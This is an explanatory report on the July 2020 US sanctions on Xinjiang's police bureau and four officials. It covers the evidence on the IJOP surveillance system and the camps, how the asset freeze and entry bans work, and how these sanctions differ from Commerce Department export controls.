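# The July 2020 US sanctions on the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and its officials

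## Who was sanctioned in July 2020, for what, and why then?

On 9 July 2020 the United States froze any American assets of the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau (XPSB), the police authority of China's Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region, and of four men who had run the region or its police: Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun, Wang Mingshan and Huo Liujun. The State Department barred officials from entering the country on the same day. In *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials Pursuant to Global Magnitsky Human Rights*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury connected all five to serious abuse of Uyghurs and other ethnic minorities, including mass arbitrary detention and severe physical abuse. It also cited a police data system, assisted by artificial intelligence (AI), that flagged people whom police might then send to detention camps.

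Xinjiang lies in China's far north-west and covers about a sixth of the country. OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, put its population at 25.85 million. About 45 per cent are Uyghurs, a mostly Sunni Muslim people with a Turkic language, and about 42 per cent are Han Chinese, the national majority. In 2009 Uyghurs rioted in the regional capital, Urumqi, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Deadly attacks in several Chinese cities followed from 2013. The government responded in May 2014 with a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it linked to separatism and religious extremism. In 2017 the authorities began detaining large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in camps that the government calls vocational education and training centres. The US Treasury, relying on press reports,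 said that more than one million people had been sent to them.

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the Treasury's financial sanctions, froze the assets. When OFAC adds a name to its list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List), it blocks that party's US property, so nobody may move or deal in it without OFAC's permission. OFAC made these designations under the Global Magnitsky programme, which the United States uses to sanction foreigners for serious human rights abuse or corruption. The programme is based on a 2016 act of Congress and Executive Order 13818, which President Donald Trump signed on 20 December 2017. A designation is an administrative decision that requires facts fitting one of the order's categories, but no trial or conviction.

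### The five designations

Treasury used three of those categories.

| Designated party | Position, as Treasury described it | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| XPSB | Regional police authority | Responsible for or complicit in serious human rights abuse, or directly or indirectly engaged in it |
| Zhu Hailun | Former deputy party secretary of Xinjiang | The same ground as the XPSB |
| Chen Quanguo | Party secretary of Xinjiang | Leader or official of an entity that engaged in serious abuse, or whose members did, relating to Chen's tenure |
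| Wang Mingshan | Director and party secretary of the XPSB | Leader or official of a blocked entity, as a result of activities related to Wang's tenure |
| Huo Liujun | Former party secretary of the XPSB | Leader or official of a blocked entity, as a result of activities related to Huo's tenure |

Because the categories require different proof, Treasury had to tie Zhu to the abuse itself, but for Huo and Wang it only had to show that they led the bureau during the conduct for which OFAC was blocking it. Their designations therefore depend on the bureau's, and their dates in office matter more than anyone else's.

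Chen was the most senior of the four. In China the Communist Party secretary of a region outranks its governor, and Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Chen Quanguo Appointed New Xinjiang Party Secretary* (2016) noted that holders of the Xinjiang post usually sit on the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Chen took the job at the end of August 2016, after a posting in Tibet, where Chen had become known for tightening control over an ethnic minority. Treasury wrote that Chen, on arrival, began a programme of surveillance, detention and indoctrination that worked through the XPSB. That reads like an accusation of direct responsibility, but Treasury sanctioned Chen on the leadership ground instead and did not explain why.

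Zhu, a Han official, supplied local knowledge, having been sent by the state to rural Xinjiang as a youth in 1975, learned Uyghur and spent a whole career there. From 2016 to 2019 Zhu headed the region's Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the party committee that directs the police and internal security, and in that post, according to Treasury, set the policies and procedures for running the camps. By July 2020 Zhu had moved to the regional legislature, Xinjiang's People's Congress. Treasury gave the new title as "Deputy Secretary", and the Council of the European Union later gave it as "Deputy Head".

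Sources disagree about when Wang and Huo led the police. Treasury's dates are close to a succession, with Huo leading from at least March 2017 to 2018 and Wang from at least May 2018. A later British sanctions listing, republished by the Government of Jersey, lists Wang as director of the bureau from February 2017 and as its party secretary from April 2019. The South China Morning Post, in *China promotes Xinjiang police chief targeted by US human rights sanctions*, also says Wang led the Xinjiang police from February 2017. By then, Wang had spent more than two decades in the security apparatus of Ili, a prefecture on the border with Kazakhstan, and had become police chief of Urumqi in December 2009, five months after the riots.

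The most likely explanation is that the bureau had two chiefs at once. Huo, a career officer and deputy chief since 2015, became party secretary in early 2017, at about the time Wang became director. Wang took on the party post as well when Huo gave it up in 2019. Treasury's phrase "at least" is consistent with this. But by Treasury's dates, Wang took charge only in May 2018, more than a year after the mass detentions began, while by the British dates he was already director when they began.

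### Treasury's account of the IJOP

Much of Treasury's case against the bureau concerns the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the Xinjiang police data system that gathers records on residents and flags people for investigation. Treasury described it as an AI-assisted system that created biometric records for millions of Uyghurs. Treasury said police use the system to track where Uyghurs go, whom they meet and what they read, and that the system then determines who might be a threat. Police sent some of the people it flagged to camps without charge or trial. Citing press reports, Treasury added that the technology "looks exclusively for Uyghurs".

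The most detailed public evidence on the system had come out fourteen months earlier. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained a copy of the mobile app officials use to communicate with the IJOP. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app, reading its source code and rebuilding many of the screens that officials see. A person who already knew the app recognised the screenshots. The researchers had no username or password and never connected to the police servers. They could see what the app requires officials to do and what kinds of alert it delivers, but the central system remained, in their words, "largely a black box".

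Officials use the app to collect personal data, report anything suspicious and carry out "investigative missions" that the central system sends them. They enter a person's height, blood type, car and religious and political status, and in some settings they must say whether the person belongs to one of 36 types marked for special attention. A few of the types are plainly about Islam, such as unofficial imams, people who went on the hajj without state permission and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others could apply to anybody, such as households that use too much electricity, people who have given up smartphones and people who seldom use the front door. The app also lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. One woman told Human Rights Watch that officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone during a visit to Xinjiang. Shortly afterwards the authorities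 took him to a camp.

This evidence supports some of Treasury's claims better than others. The claim that the IJOP tracks movements and contacts is well supported. The system follows phones, identity cards and vehicles, and it sends officers to question people merely for being linked to someone who is abroad or under watch. The claim about what people read has less support, mainly phone checks for forbidden content and web addresses. Treasury also attributed all of the biometric collection to the IJOP. The authorities did take DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from Xinjiang residents aged 12 to 65, but Human Rights Watch described this as a separate collection drive, whose results police can link to other records through a person's identity number.

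It is harder to say whether the system counts as AI. Much of it appeared to Human Rights Watch to run on simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. The organisation could not tell how far the central system used more advanced analysis, and it suspected that the authorities had oversold the system. By contrast, James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined leaked police documents for ICIJ, called the IJOP a machine-learning platform that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. His expert assessment rests on documents, and nobody has published the central system's code. The term "AI-assisted" is defensible on this evidence, but nobody has shown that a learned model, rather than a list of rules, chose who went to the camps.

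Treasury's statement that the IJOP looks only for Uyghurs is the weakest part of its account, and the press reporting behind it seems to have been about a different system. In April 2019 the *New York Times* published an investigation of facial recognition in China. As Hong Kong Free Press (2019) summarised it, software in the country's surveillance cameras was programmed to "look exclusively for Uighurs based on their appearance" and to keep records of their movements. Treasury's sentence about the IJOP repeats this almost word for word. Treasury also calls the IJOP one of the first examples of a government using AI for racial profiling, which experts in the *Times* had said about the camera systems.

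Most of those cameras were outside Xinjiang. The summary in Hong Kong Free Press places them in cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou, on the east coast, and does not mention the IJOP. The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* adds the coastal province of Fujian and the central city of Sanmenxia, where a system checked 500,000 times in one month whether residents were Uyghurs. Treasury appears to have applied a description of these systems to the IJOP.

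Procurement documents show that the IJOP takes in footage from cameras, some of which can recognise faces, so ethnic sorting somewhere in the system is possible, but nothing in the app supports this. Human Rights Watch concluded that the IJOP collects data on everyone in Xinjiang and that most of the behaviour it treats as suspicious is ethnically and religiously neutral. The organisation first reported that the app included facial recognition, but according to its *Corrections*, the code from Face++, a Chinese facial recognition product, was in the log-in function and did not work.

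The IJOP can still be discriminatory even if its rules apply to everyone on paper, because officials decide whom to visit, whose phone to search and whose piety counts as extremism. OHCHR judged that the heightened focus on Muslim minorities "through the lens of 'extremism'" was likely to be discriminatory in intent or effect. The bureau's designation also doesn't depend on the mistaken sentence. Its legal ground was serious human rights abuse, and the mass detentions would satisfy that whatever criteria the software used.

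### The leaked documents and the UN assessment

The app could not show how often flagged people were detained. The China Cables, a set of secret Chinese government papers from 2017, provided that evidence when ICIJ and 17 media partners published them in November 2019. Four of the papers are short police bulletins on the daily use of the IJOP. According to one, the system listed 24,412 "suspicious persons" during one week in June 2017. Officials put 15,683 of them in camps and formally arrested another 706. The bulletin gives practical reasons for the shortfall: police could not find some people, others had died and someone else was using their identity cards, and some students and government officials were "difficult to handle".

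About 64 per cent of the people flagged that week went to a camp. This is the strongest evidence for Treasury's claim that the IJOP contributed to the detentions. It also makes the question about Wang's dates more important, because he was already leading the police that June, according to the British and *South China Morning Post* accounts.

The longest of the papers is a nine-page manual for running the camps, dated November 2017, with Zhu's name at the top. In *A Xinjiang scholar’s close reading of the China Cables*, Byler (2019) described it as signed and approved by Zhu and counted 25 key points in it. Staff were to double-lock dormitory doors, watch detainees during classes, meals and toilet breaks, and keep them for at least a year. A points system measured each detainee's "ideological transformation" and helped decide when the person could see relatives or leave. Staff were also to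 prevent escapes and "never allow abnormal deaths". Treasury quoted "escapes" and "abnormal deaths", almost certainly from this manual, when it set out the case against Zhu. It also cited former detainees' reports that fellow inmates had died after torture.

Some of the manual's instructions were meant to protect detainees. Camps had to allow them a weekly telephone call with their families and guard against disease, fire and earthquakes. Former detainees told reporters that staff widely ignored the rule about calls. The manual is therefore good evidence of what Zhu approved and how closed the camps were meant to be, but poor evidence of what happened inside them, for which survivors' testimony matters more.

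The Chinese government called the papers "pure fabrication and fake news". Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched every official template he had seen. OHCHR was more cautious about the China Cables and later leaks, including the Xinjiang Police Files, a cache from police computers that became public in 2022, too late to have played any part in the 2020 decision. It verified some of the documents and found those "highly likely to be authentic", but it could not verify others and based no finding on a leaked document alone. The Police Files include a June 2018 speech in which China's minister of public security spoke of 7,629 "convenience police stations" in Xinjiang. These were street-corner posts, a system Chen had brought from Tibet.

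OHCHR gathered its own testimony by interviewing 40 people with first-hand knowledge of the region, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in its facilities since 2016. It concluded that the authorities had arbitrarily detained members of Muslim minorities on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that allegations of patterns of torture or ill-treatment were credible. It said the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The assessment adds less on surveillance than it might seem to, because OHCHR relied on the China Cables and Human Rights Watch's study of the app. Its conclusions support Treasury's account of the abuse, but they name no individual official and don't establish how responsible each of the four men was.

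China rejects all of this. It says the centres were schools that taught Mandarin, job skills and law to people influenced by extremism, and that the centres worked. The Chinese embassy in London told reporters in 2019 that there were "no so-called 'detention camps'" in Xinjiang, that trainees could go home regularly, and that the region had seen no terrorist incidents for three years, after thousands since the 1990s. That December, the region's governor announced that all the trainees had graduated. When OHCHR published its assessment, China's mission to the UN issued a long rebuttal blaming "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", as reported in the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted by ICIJ called the assessment a political tool for containing China.

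The violence that China cites was real, and OHCHR did not dispute that the government faced a terrorist threat. The description of the centres as schools is much harder to accept. Under the manual, a "student" could leave only for illness or other special circumstances, and only under escort. China's own rules also allowed police to send people to a centre for conduct too minor to be a crime.

### Why July 2020

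By the summer of 2020 most of this evidence was old. Human Rights Watch had called for Global Magnitsky sanctions on Chen in May 2019. In the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Xinjiang* (2020), a statement issued the day after the designations, Representative James McGovern and Senator Marco Rubio called the sanctions "long overdue" and wrote that members of Congress had been asking for them for more than two years. Other departments had acted before the Treasury did. The Commerce Department, for instance, had restricted exports to the XPSB in October 2019.

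Trump told Axios on 19 June 2020 that he had held off on Treasury sanctions over the camps because "we were in the middle of a major trade deal" (*Trump held off on Xinjiang sanctions for China trade deal*). He put the purchases China might make under the deal at $250 billion. He argued that new sanctions do not belong in the middle of a negotiation, and that his tariffs had hurt China more than any sanction would.

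Trump also said that nobody had ever raised the Magnitsky Act with him in connection with China, and that he would study it if somebody did. This is hard to reconcile with his previous answer, because if he was holding back sanctions for the sake of a trade deal, he had presumably heard that they were an option. Perhaps advisers had discussed the penalties with him without naming the statute. But Rubio and others had been naming it in public for two years, and Axios reported that China hawks inside the administration were privately frustrated that Trump had not used it. John Bolton, his former national security adviser, wrote in a memoir that Trump had given China's president, Xi Jinping, a green light to continue with the camps, which Trump denied.

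Two days before the interview, on 17 June, Trump had signed the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act, which Axios described as Congress's attempt to pressure him into imposing sanctions. On 2 July McGovern and Rubio led 76 other members of Congress in a letter that again asked for Global Magnitsky sanctions, this time on officials behind forced sterilisations. Treasury acted a week later and did not explain the timing. Trump was by then speaking of the trade negotiation in the past tense, and how much the pressure from Congress mattered is unknown. Treasury relied on the executive order of December 2017, not the new act, so it had had the power to designate all five for two and a half years.

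## What did the asset freeze and the visa bans forbid?

The asset freeze mostly restricts Americans and their banks. *Executive Order 13818* (Trump, 2017) blocks a designated party's property if it is in the United States or later arrives there, or if a US person holds or controls it.

A "US person" is any US citizen or permanent resident, wherever they are; any company organised under US law, including its foreign branches; or anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese camera salesman, for example, is a US person while attending a trade fair in Las Vegas. A subsidiary that an American company incorporates in Shanghai is not a US person, although its American employees are.

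### What US persons may not do

US persons may not give a blocked party funds, goods or services, or receive any from it. For instance, an American company could not buy face images from the bureau to train its software, or accept them as a gift. eCFR's *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2024), the government's online text of the rules, lists legal, accounting, transport and public relations work among the forbidden services. OFAC first issued regulations under the order in June 2018 and reissued them in March 2024 (OFAC, 2024), so some of the current details may be newer than the designations.

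The sanctions applied even to contracts signed before the designation. If an American company had agreed in 2018 to maintain the bureau's servers, it had to stop once it learned of the designation, unless OFAC licensed the work.

A US bank holding a blocked party's money does not confiscate it but must keep it in an interest-bearing account that the owner cannot use. The U.S. Department of the Treasury told holders in July 2020 that they must report such property to OFAC. Holders also had to file a yearly report by 30 September listing all blocked property they held on 30 June, according to OFAC's *Reminder to file the 2020 Annual Report of Blocked Property*. OFAC designated the five parties nine days after the June date, so any property of theirs would first have appeared in the annual reports for 2021.

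The sanctions also block companies in which the five together own at least half, but not institutions that they merely lead. Zhu's designation, for example, did not block the Xinjiang People's Congress. Under the current regulations, an American could have routine dealings with the congress as long as Zhu took no part in them, directly or indirectly, but could not negotiate with Zhu or sign a contract that he had signed. This distinction doesn't matter for the police, because OFAC blocked the bureau itself.

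### Licences and exemptions

OFAC can license transactions that the order forbids. A general licence covers anyone who meets its terms, without the need to apply. A specific licence authorises a particular transaction for the party that applied. The current general licences cover emergency medical care, the official business of the US government and the United Nations, and some charitable projects. An American charity running a clinic in Xinjiang could pay the police for a permit, but it could not give them a grant.

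Donations to the bureau need OFAC's permission, even if they consist of food or medicine. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the order's main statutory basis, normally exempts humanitarian gifts from a president's sanctions, but Trump prohibited them after finding that they would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency. OFAC has since issued a licence that lets individuals, including the four men, obtain American food, medicine or medical devices in quantities for personal use, but it does not cover organisations such as the bureau.

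### The risk for suppliers

A Chinese company that sells cameras to the bureau breaks none of these prohibitions if no American person, bank or supplier takes part in the deal. Treasury could still sanction the company for helping the bureau, under a separate power in the order.

The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, may block anyone who has "materially assisted, sponsored, or provided financial, material, or technological support" for the abuse itself, for a party that OFAC has already blocked, or for an organisation that has committed abuse but is not on the sanctions list. The order applies this to "any person", while OFAC's regulations restate the clause under the heading of "any foreign person". A foreign supplier could therefore be blocked under either wording.

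OFAC could therefore have sanctioned the bureau's suppliers before July 2020 by showing that they had supported serious human rights abuse or a police force that committed it. The designation made the case easier to prove, because OFAC now has to show only that the customer was blocked and that the support was material. It doesn't have to connect a particular camera to a particular detention, and the clause doesn't require the supplier to have known how the police would use the equipment.

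The definition of support closely fits surveillance work. It includes computers, communications equipment, electronic devices, and technical information such as models, blueprints and manuals. The list does not name software, but the definition begins with "any property, tangible or intangible", and the clause also covers services. A company that provided servers for the IJOP, wrote code for it or trained officers to use it could fall under this language.

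Two cases from other countries suggest how broadly OFAC will apply the clause. The U.S. Department of State's *Global Magnitsky Human Rights Accountability Act Annual Report* (2021) lists Satish Seemar, a horse trainer for the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, whom OFAC designated in December 2020 for supporting Kadyrov. If training horses is enough, the support need not be related to the abuse. In September 2025 OFAC used the same clause against the Lex Institute, a Brazilian company that owned the home of Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge under US sanctions. According to the report's 2026 edition, OFAC removed both the company and Moraes from the list that December.

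A supplier is blocked only if Treasury decides to block it, and the order does not require Treasury to consider anyone. A National Law Review article on the SDN List describes counterparties ending their dealings with listed parties and international transactions becoming "nearly impossible". That could ruin a camera maker with customers abroad but might barely affect a company that sells only to Chinese police forces and buys its parts in China.

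### Getting off the list

The order does not require OFAC to warn anyone before a designation. Trump reasoned that people can move money instantly, so a warning would make the freeze ineffective. He made this finding for parties who might have a "constitutional presence" in the United States, roughly enough of a connection to claim constitutional protections such as due process. The bureau and the four men probably have no such presence.

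A listed party can challenge its designation afterwards by arguing that OFAC had an insufficient basis for it or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply. Under the older procedure, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, the party wrote to OFAC's director and could propose remedies, such as the resignation of particular people. OFAC (2026) opened an online portal for these petitions on 29 June 2026 and plans to phase out applications by email. A listed party can also use the portal to request a "courtesy document", which lists the unclassified sources behind its designation.

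Global Sanctions' *US De-listing* describes the rest of the delisting process. OFAC tries to check within seven to ten business days that a petition is complete, then reinvestigates the case and typically sends any first questionnaire within 90 days. It has no fixed deadline for a decision. A party that is refused may apply again, but OFAC expects new arguments or evidence. A listed party can also challenge the designation in a US federal court, and American lawyers may represent it without a specific licence as long as their fees come from permitted funds, normally from outside the United States.

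Chen, Wang or Huo would have a weak argument if they cited resignation, the usual example of changed circumstances, because Treasury designated them under categories for anyone who is "or has been" a leader or official of the relevant body. Huo had already left the police post. Disputing what happened during their time in office would be a stronger argument. The bureau could in principle cite a change in its conduct, which would presumably mean showing OFAC that the mass detentions had ended and would not resume.

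OFAC can also remove names without a petition. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* reported in July 2026 that OFAC had dropped 84 entries, including dead people, defunct organisations and some targets it had sanctioned more than 20 years earlier.

### The entry bans

Three separate legal provisions kept Xinjiang officials out of the United States, and only one of them depended on the Treasury's designations.

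| Provision | Whom it barred | Their families |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7031(c) of the 2020 appropriations law | Chen, Zhu and Wang, by name | Immediate family members barred |
| Section 212(a)(3)(C) of the Immigration and Nationality Act | Other Communist Party officials, without names | State may bar them |
| Section 2 of Executive Order 13818 | Chen, Zhu, Wang and Huo | No provision for them |

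Under Section 7031(c), the Secretary of State must bar foreign officials from entering the United States if there is credible information that they were involved in significant corruption or a gross violation of human rights, even if they have not applied for a visa. Human Rights First's *U.S. Visa Sanctions Under Section 7031(c)* (2025) describes the standard as slightly stricter than the Global Magnitsky one. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo applied Section 7031(c) to Chen, Zhu and Wang in a State Department statement. He identified Zhu as party secretary of the Political and Legal Affairs Commission, a post Zhu had left the year before.

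Pompeo did not explain why he left out Huo. The stricter standard does little to explain it, since Treasury had sanctioned Wang and Huo on the same leadership ground and Pompeo still named Wang. Huo no longer led the police, but that is also a weak explanation, because the State Department had used Section 7031(c) against 13 former Salvadoran military officials in January 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2020 Foreign Operations Appropriations* (2020).

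Huo was barred from entering the United States even though the separate visa bans did not cover him. Section 2 of the executive order suspends the entry of foreigners whom the government has determined to meet its criteria, and the State Department confirmed in its annual report that this applies to everyone designated under the order, unless an exception applies. In practice, the visa bans on Chen, Zhu and Wang therefore added only a ban on their immediate families. Huo's relatives were not automatically banned, though the State Department could still have refused them visas on other grounds.

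The ban under Section 7031(c) does not apply if an official's entry would further important law enforcement objectives, or if the United States must admit the official under its agreement as host of the UN headquarters. The ban therefore would not have stopped Chen from entering as part of a Chinese delegation to the UN. The Secretary of State may also waive the ban for a compelling national interest, or because the circumstances behind it have changed enough.

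The State Department does use some of these powers. Keith, in *Neither Shaming nor Naming*, analysed figures that the department gave a senator. From December 2020 to December 2024, it issued 61 national-interest waivers worldwide, all but one of them for people involved in human rights abuse, and allowed ten visits to the UN. Some people received several waivers for separate trips, so fewer than 61 people received them. The department did not lift any ban on the grounds that circumstances had changed, which suggests that a reformed official would have had little reason to expect it to do so.

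The State Department does not have to establish a human rights violation to bar someone under Section 212(a)(3)(C). The Secretary needs "reasonable ground to believe" that the person's entry or activities would have potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences, according to the law as quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *9 FAM 40.33 Foreign Policy* (2009), an extract from the department's visa manual. In October 2019, the department announced that it would use this power against officials responsible for, or complicit in, abuses in Xinjiang. In July 2020, Pompeo applied it to more of these officials and warned that their families might face the same restrictions.

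He did not name them or say how many there were, and Human Rights First (2020) could describe them only as "unspecified". US law generally keeps visa records confidential, but Congress has expressly allowed the State Department to publish designations under Section 7031(c), which is probably why the department named three men and withheld the other names. Keith's figures cover only Section 7031(c), so they can't be used to count the others. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether this ban covered a handful of senior officials or hundreds of lower-ranking people.

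### A freeze without known US assets

A regional police force in China has little reason to keep money in New York, and it presumably pays its staff and makes most of its purchases in yuan. But the freeze also covers any of its property that enters the United States later, including a payment that only passes through. If the bureau bought equipment from a third country in dollars and the transfer reached a US bank, the bank would have to hold the money in a blocked account and could not send it back.

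The order does not require foreign banks to freeze accounts in their own countries, because only their offices in the United States count as US persons. Many still automatically check customers and payments against the SDN List. They depend on American banks to move dollars, and a foreign bank that sends a prohibited payment through New York could itself breach US law by causing an American bank to violate the sanctions. OFAC could also designate a foreign bank for giving a blocked party financial support. A bank in Singapore or Zurich is therefore safer turning away a listed customer, even where local law would let it open the account.

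The financial restrictions probably matter more to the four men than to the bureau. A police force can work entirely through Chinese banks, but a senior official may want a foreign account, a flat abroad or an overseas education for a grandchild. An American university could not accept tuition from Chen, whoever the student was, and American card networks could not honour a bank card issued to him. How much this affected the four depends on what they owned or wanted outside China, which Treasury did not disclose.

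Treasury's announcement did not identify any frozen property belonging to the five sanctioned parties. The State Department did not mention any in its entries on them in December 2020, although it wrote in the same report that it prioritised sanctions likely to have a "tangible and significant impact". These omissions are weak evidence that there was nothing to freeze, because holders report blocked property to OFAC and not to the public. A bank could have blocked a small account in July 2020 without anyone outside the bank and the government knowing.

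## How do these sanctions differ from export controls?

Before OFAC froze the XPSB's assets, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, had already put the bureau on its Entity List on 9 October 2019. Anyone who wants to send a listed party goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence from BIS. Both measures apply when an American company sells equipment to the police, but each also covers dealings that the other does not.

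### The October 2019 listing

BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 organisations in China. Twenty were police bodies: the XPSB, 18 subordinate bureaus in places such as Urumqi and Kashgar, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were technology companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Yitu and Megvii. Human Rights Watch found inactive code from Megvii's Face++ product in the IJOP app.

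BIS accused the police bodies of acting against US foreign policy interests and the companies of enabling such activities. It linked all 28 to human rights abuses in China's campaign of repression, mass detention and "high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury makes these decisions by majority vote. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can therefore list an organisation for what it might do, whereas Treasury's case against the XPSB in 2020 depended on abuse that had already happened.

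The licence requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). This means anything in the United States, American-made items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain American parts or were made with American technology. Exporters need a licence even for goods they could normally send to China without one, such as an office printer.

BIS presumes it will deny a licence for most items. It decides case by case on a small group of items, mainly equipment for detecting explosives or for detecting and protecting against chemical, biological and radiation hazards. An exporter might therefore get a licence to sell the police an American explosives detector, but probably not a server. Goods already aboard a ship or plane on 9 October 2019 could still be delivered.

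### What each measure follows

Export controls apply to an item wherever it goes, while blocking sanctions apply to dealings with a sanctioned person. A server made in Texas remains subject to US export rules after a company in Munich buys it, so the company needs a BIS licence to sell it to the XPSB even if no American takes part. Under the blocking sanctions, a US person may not supply the XPSB with a server, wherever it was made, and a US bank may not process the payment. BIS's *Commerce Rule Advances U.S. National Security by Enhancing Coordination* (2024) describes the division similarly, with export controls focused on items and OFAC's sanctions on financial dealings.

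For the XPSB, the July 2020 sanctions mainly added restrictions on payments, services and American purchases from the police. They also froze the assets of four individuals, whereas the 2019 action listed only organisations.

| | Entity List | Global Magnitsky asset freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | BIS, in the Commerce Department | OFAC, in the Treasury |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the EAR | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, Global Magnitsky Act and Executive Order 13818 |
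| Who must comply | Anyone, of any nationality, who exports, re-exports or transfers an item subject to the EAR | US persons, and foreigners who cause a violation |
| What it covers | Goods, software and technology going to the listed party | Property, payments, goods and services, in either direction |
| Subsidiaries | In December 2026, only those that BIS lists or that are not legally distinct from the listed party | Any company in which blocked parties together own at least half |
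| Maximum civil penalty | $374,474 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | $377,700 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater |
| Maximum criminal penalty | $1 million fine; 20 years in prison for individuals | $1 million fine; 20 years in prison for individuals |
| How a listing ends | Unanimous vote of the committee | OFAC decision, with or without a petition, or a court ruling |

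The civil maximum for export controls comes from Compute Law Blog, and the one for the sanctions comes from eCFR. The fixed sums matter only for small deals. On a $5 million contract, either agency could seek up to $10 million, twice the contract's value. Both can impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know it was breaking the rules, though its knowledge affects the size of the fine. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

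BIS can also cut a company off from American goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists "loss of export privileges" among the penalties for breaking export controls. For a foreign dealer with no property in the United States, that loss may be more serious than a fine that American officials would struggle to collect.

The Entity List is probably harder to leave than the SDN List. A majority of the committee can add an organisation, but removal has to be unanimous, so a single department can block it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* reported no additions or removals in the first half of 2026, which it called unusually quiet. The listings are also independent, so if OFAC took the XPSB off the SDN List, the police would still need BIS's permission to receive American equipment.

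### Five transactions with the XPSB

An American company that ships the XPSB a server without permission violates both the export controls and the sanctions. The EAR applies because the server is leaving the United States, wherever its parts came from, and the sanctions apply because a US person is supplying goods to a blocked party. The company would need licences from both BIS and OFAC, because an OFAC licence doesn't replace a BIS one. Between October 2019 and July 2020, it would have needed only the BIS licence.

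A German dealer that resells an American-made chip to the XPSB breaks the export controls, because the chip remains subject to the EAR in Germany and sending it on to China is a re-export. The asset freeze doesn't bind the dealer unless an American employee handles the sale or the payment passes through a US bank. If the dealer instead sold a German machine with the chip inside, the export controls would usually apply only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 per cent of the machine's value, the usual threshold for goods going to China.

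A Chinese company that sells the police a Chinese camera for yuan violates neither the sanctions nor the export controls if the camera has no American content and doesn't depend on American technology in a way that brings it under the EAR. This is true even of Hikvision and Dahua, whose own listing restricts the American items they can receive but not their sales to the police. The seller's only risk is that OFAC might sanction it for material support. The Xinjiang police probably buy most of their cameras this way, since China has several of the world's largest camera makers.

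If the buyer pays for the same camera in dollars through a bank in New York, the export controls still don't apply, but the sanctions do. The New York bank must block the money, so the seller doesn't get paid. If the bank misses the XPSB's name and lets the payment through, it has violated the sanctions, and the Chinese seller and the seller's bank may have violated them too.

An American company that offers the XPSB a cloud AI service, such as matching faces in photographs that officers upload, breaks the July 2020 sanctions because it is providing a service to a blocked party. It is less clear whether export controls also prohibit this. If the police download the software, the company is exporting an item and needs a BIS licence. But if the software stays on the company's servers and only the results go to Xinjiang, BIS has generally treated this as a service, which the Entity List does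 not cover. Compute Law Blog notes a BIS warning that cloud access for restricted users can trigger a licence requirement, so a company cannot assume that every such service is exempt.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap for large amounts of computing power. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies getting around chip controls by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

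The rule would probably not catch the face-matching service. It controls the movement of chips, not the sale of the service, and matching photographs for one police force probably would not need that much capacity. Its wording also refers to companies, which may not include a police bureau. The rule could matter more if a Chinese contractor rented a large foreign data centre to train surveillance models for the police.

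### The 2024 rule and the four men

Since March 2024, an OFAC designation under some sanctions programmes has automatically brought export controls with it. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations End-User Controls* (2024) applied a licence requirement to everyone blocked under 14 programmes. The requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will deny a licence. Seven of the programmes concern Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, four concern drug trafficking and other organised crime, two concern terrorism, and one concerns weapons of mass destruction.

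BIS called the rule a "backstop" for deals outside OFAC's reach. If a Turkish trader sells American electronics to a blocked Russian company and no US person or bank takes part, OFAC's prohibitions don't apply to the sale, but the export controls do. Twelve of the 14 programmes already carried some export restrictions, though several covered only luxury goods or firearms. The rule made the restrictions broader and more uniform. BIS expected the new requirements to add only about 20 licence applications a year.

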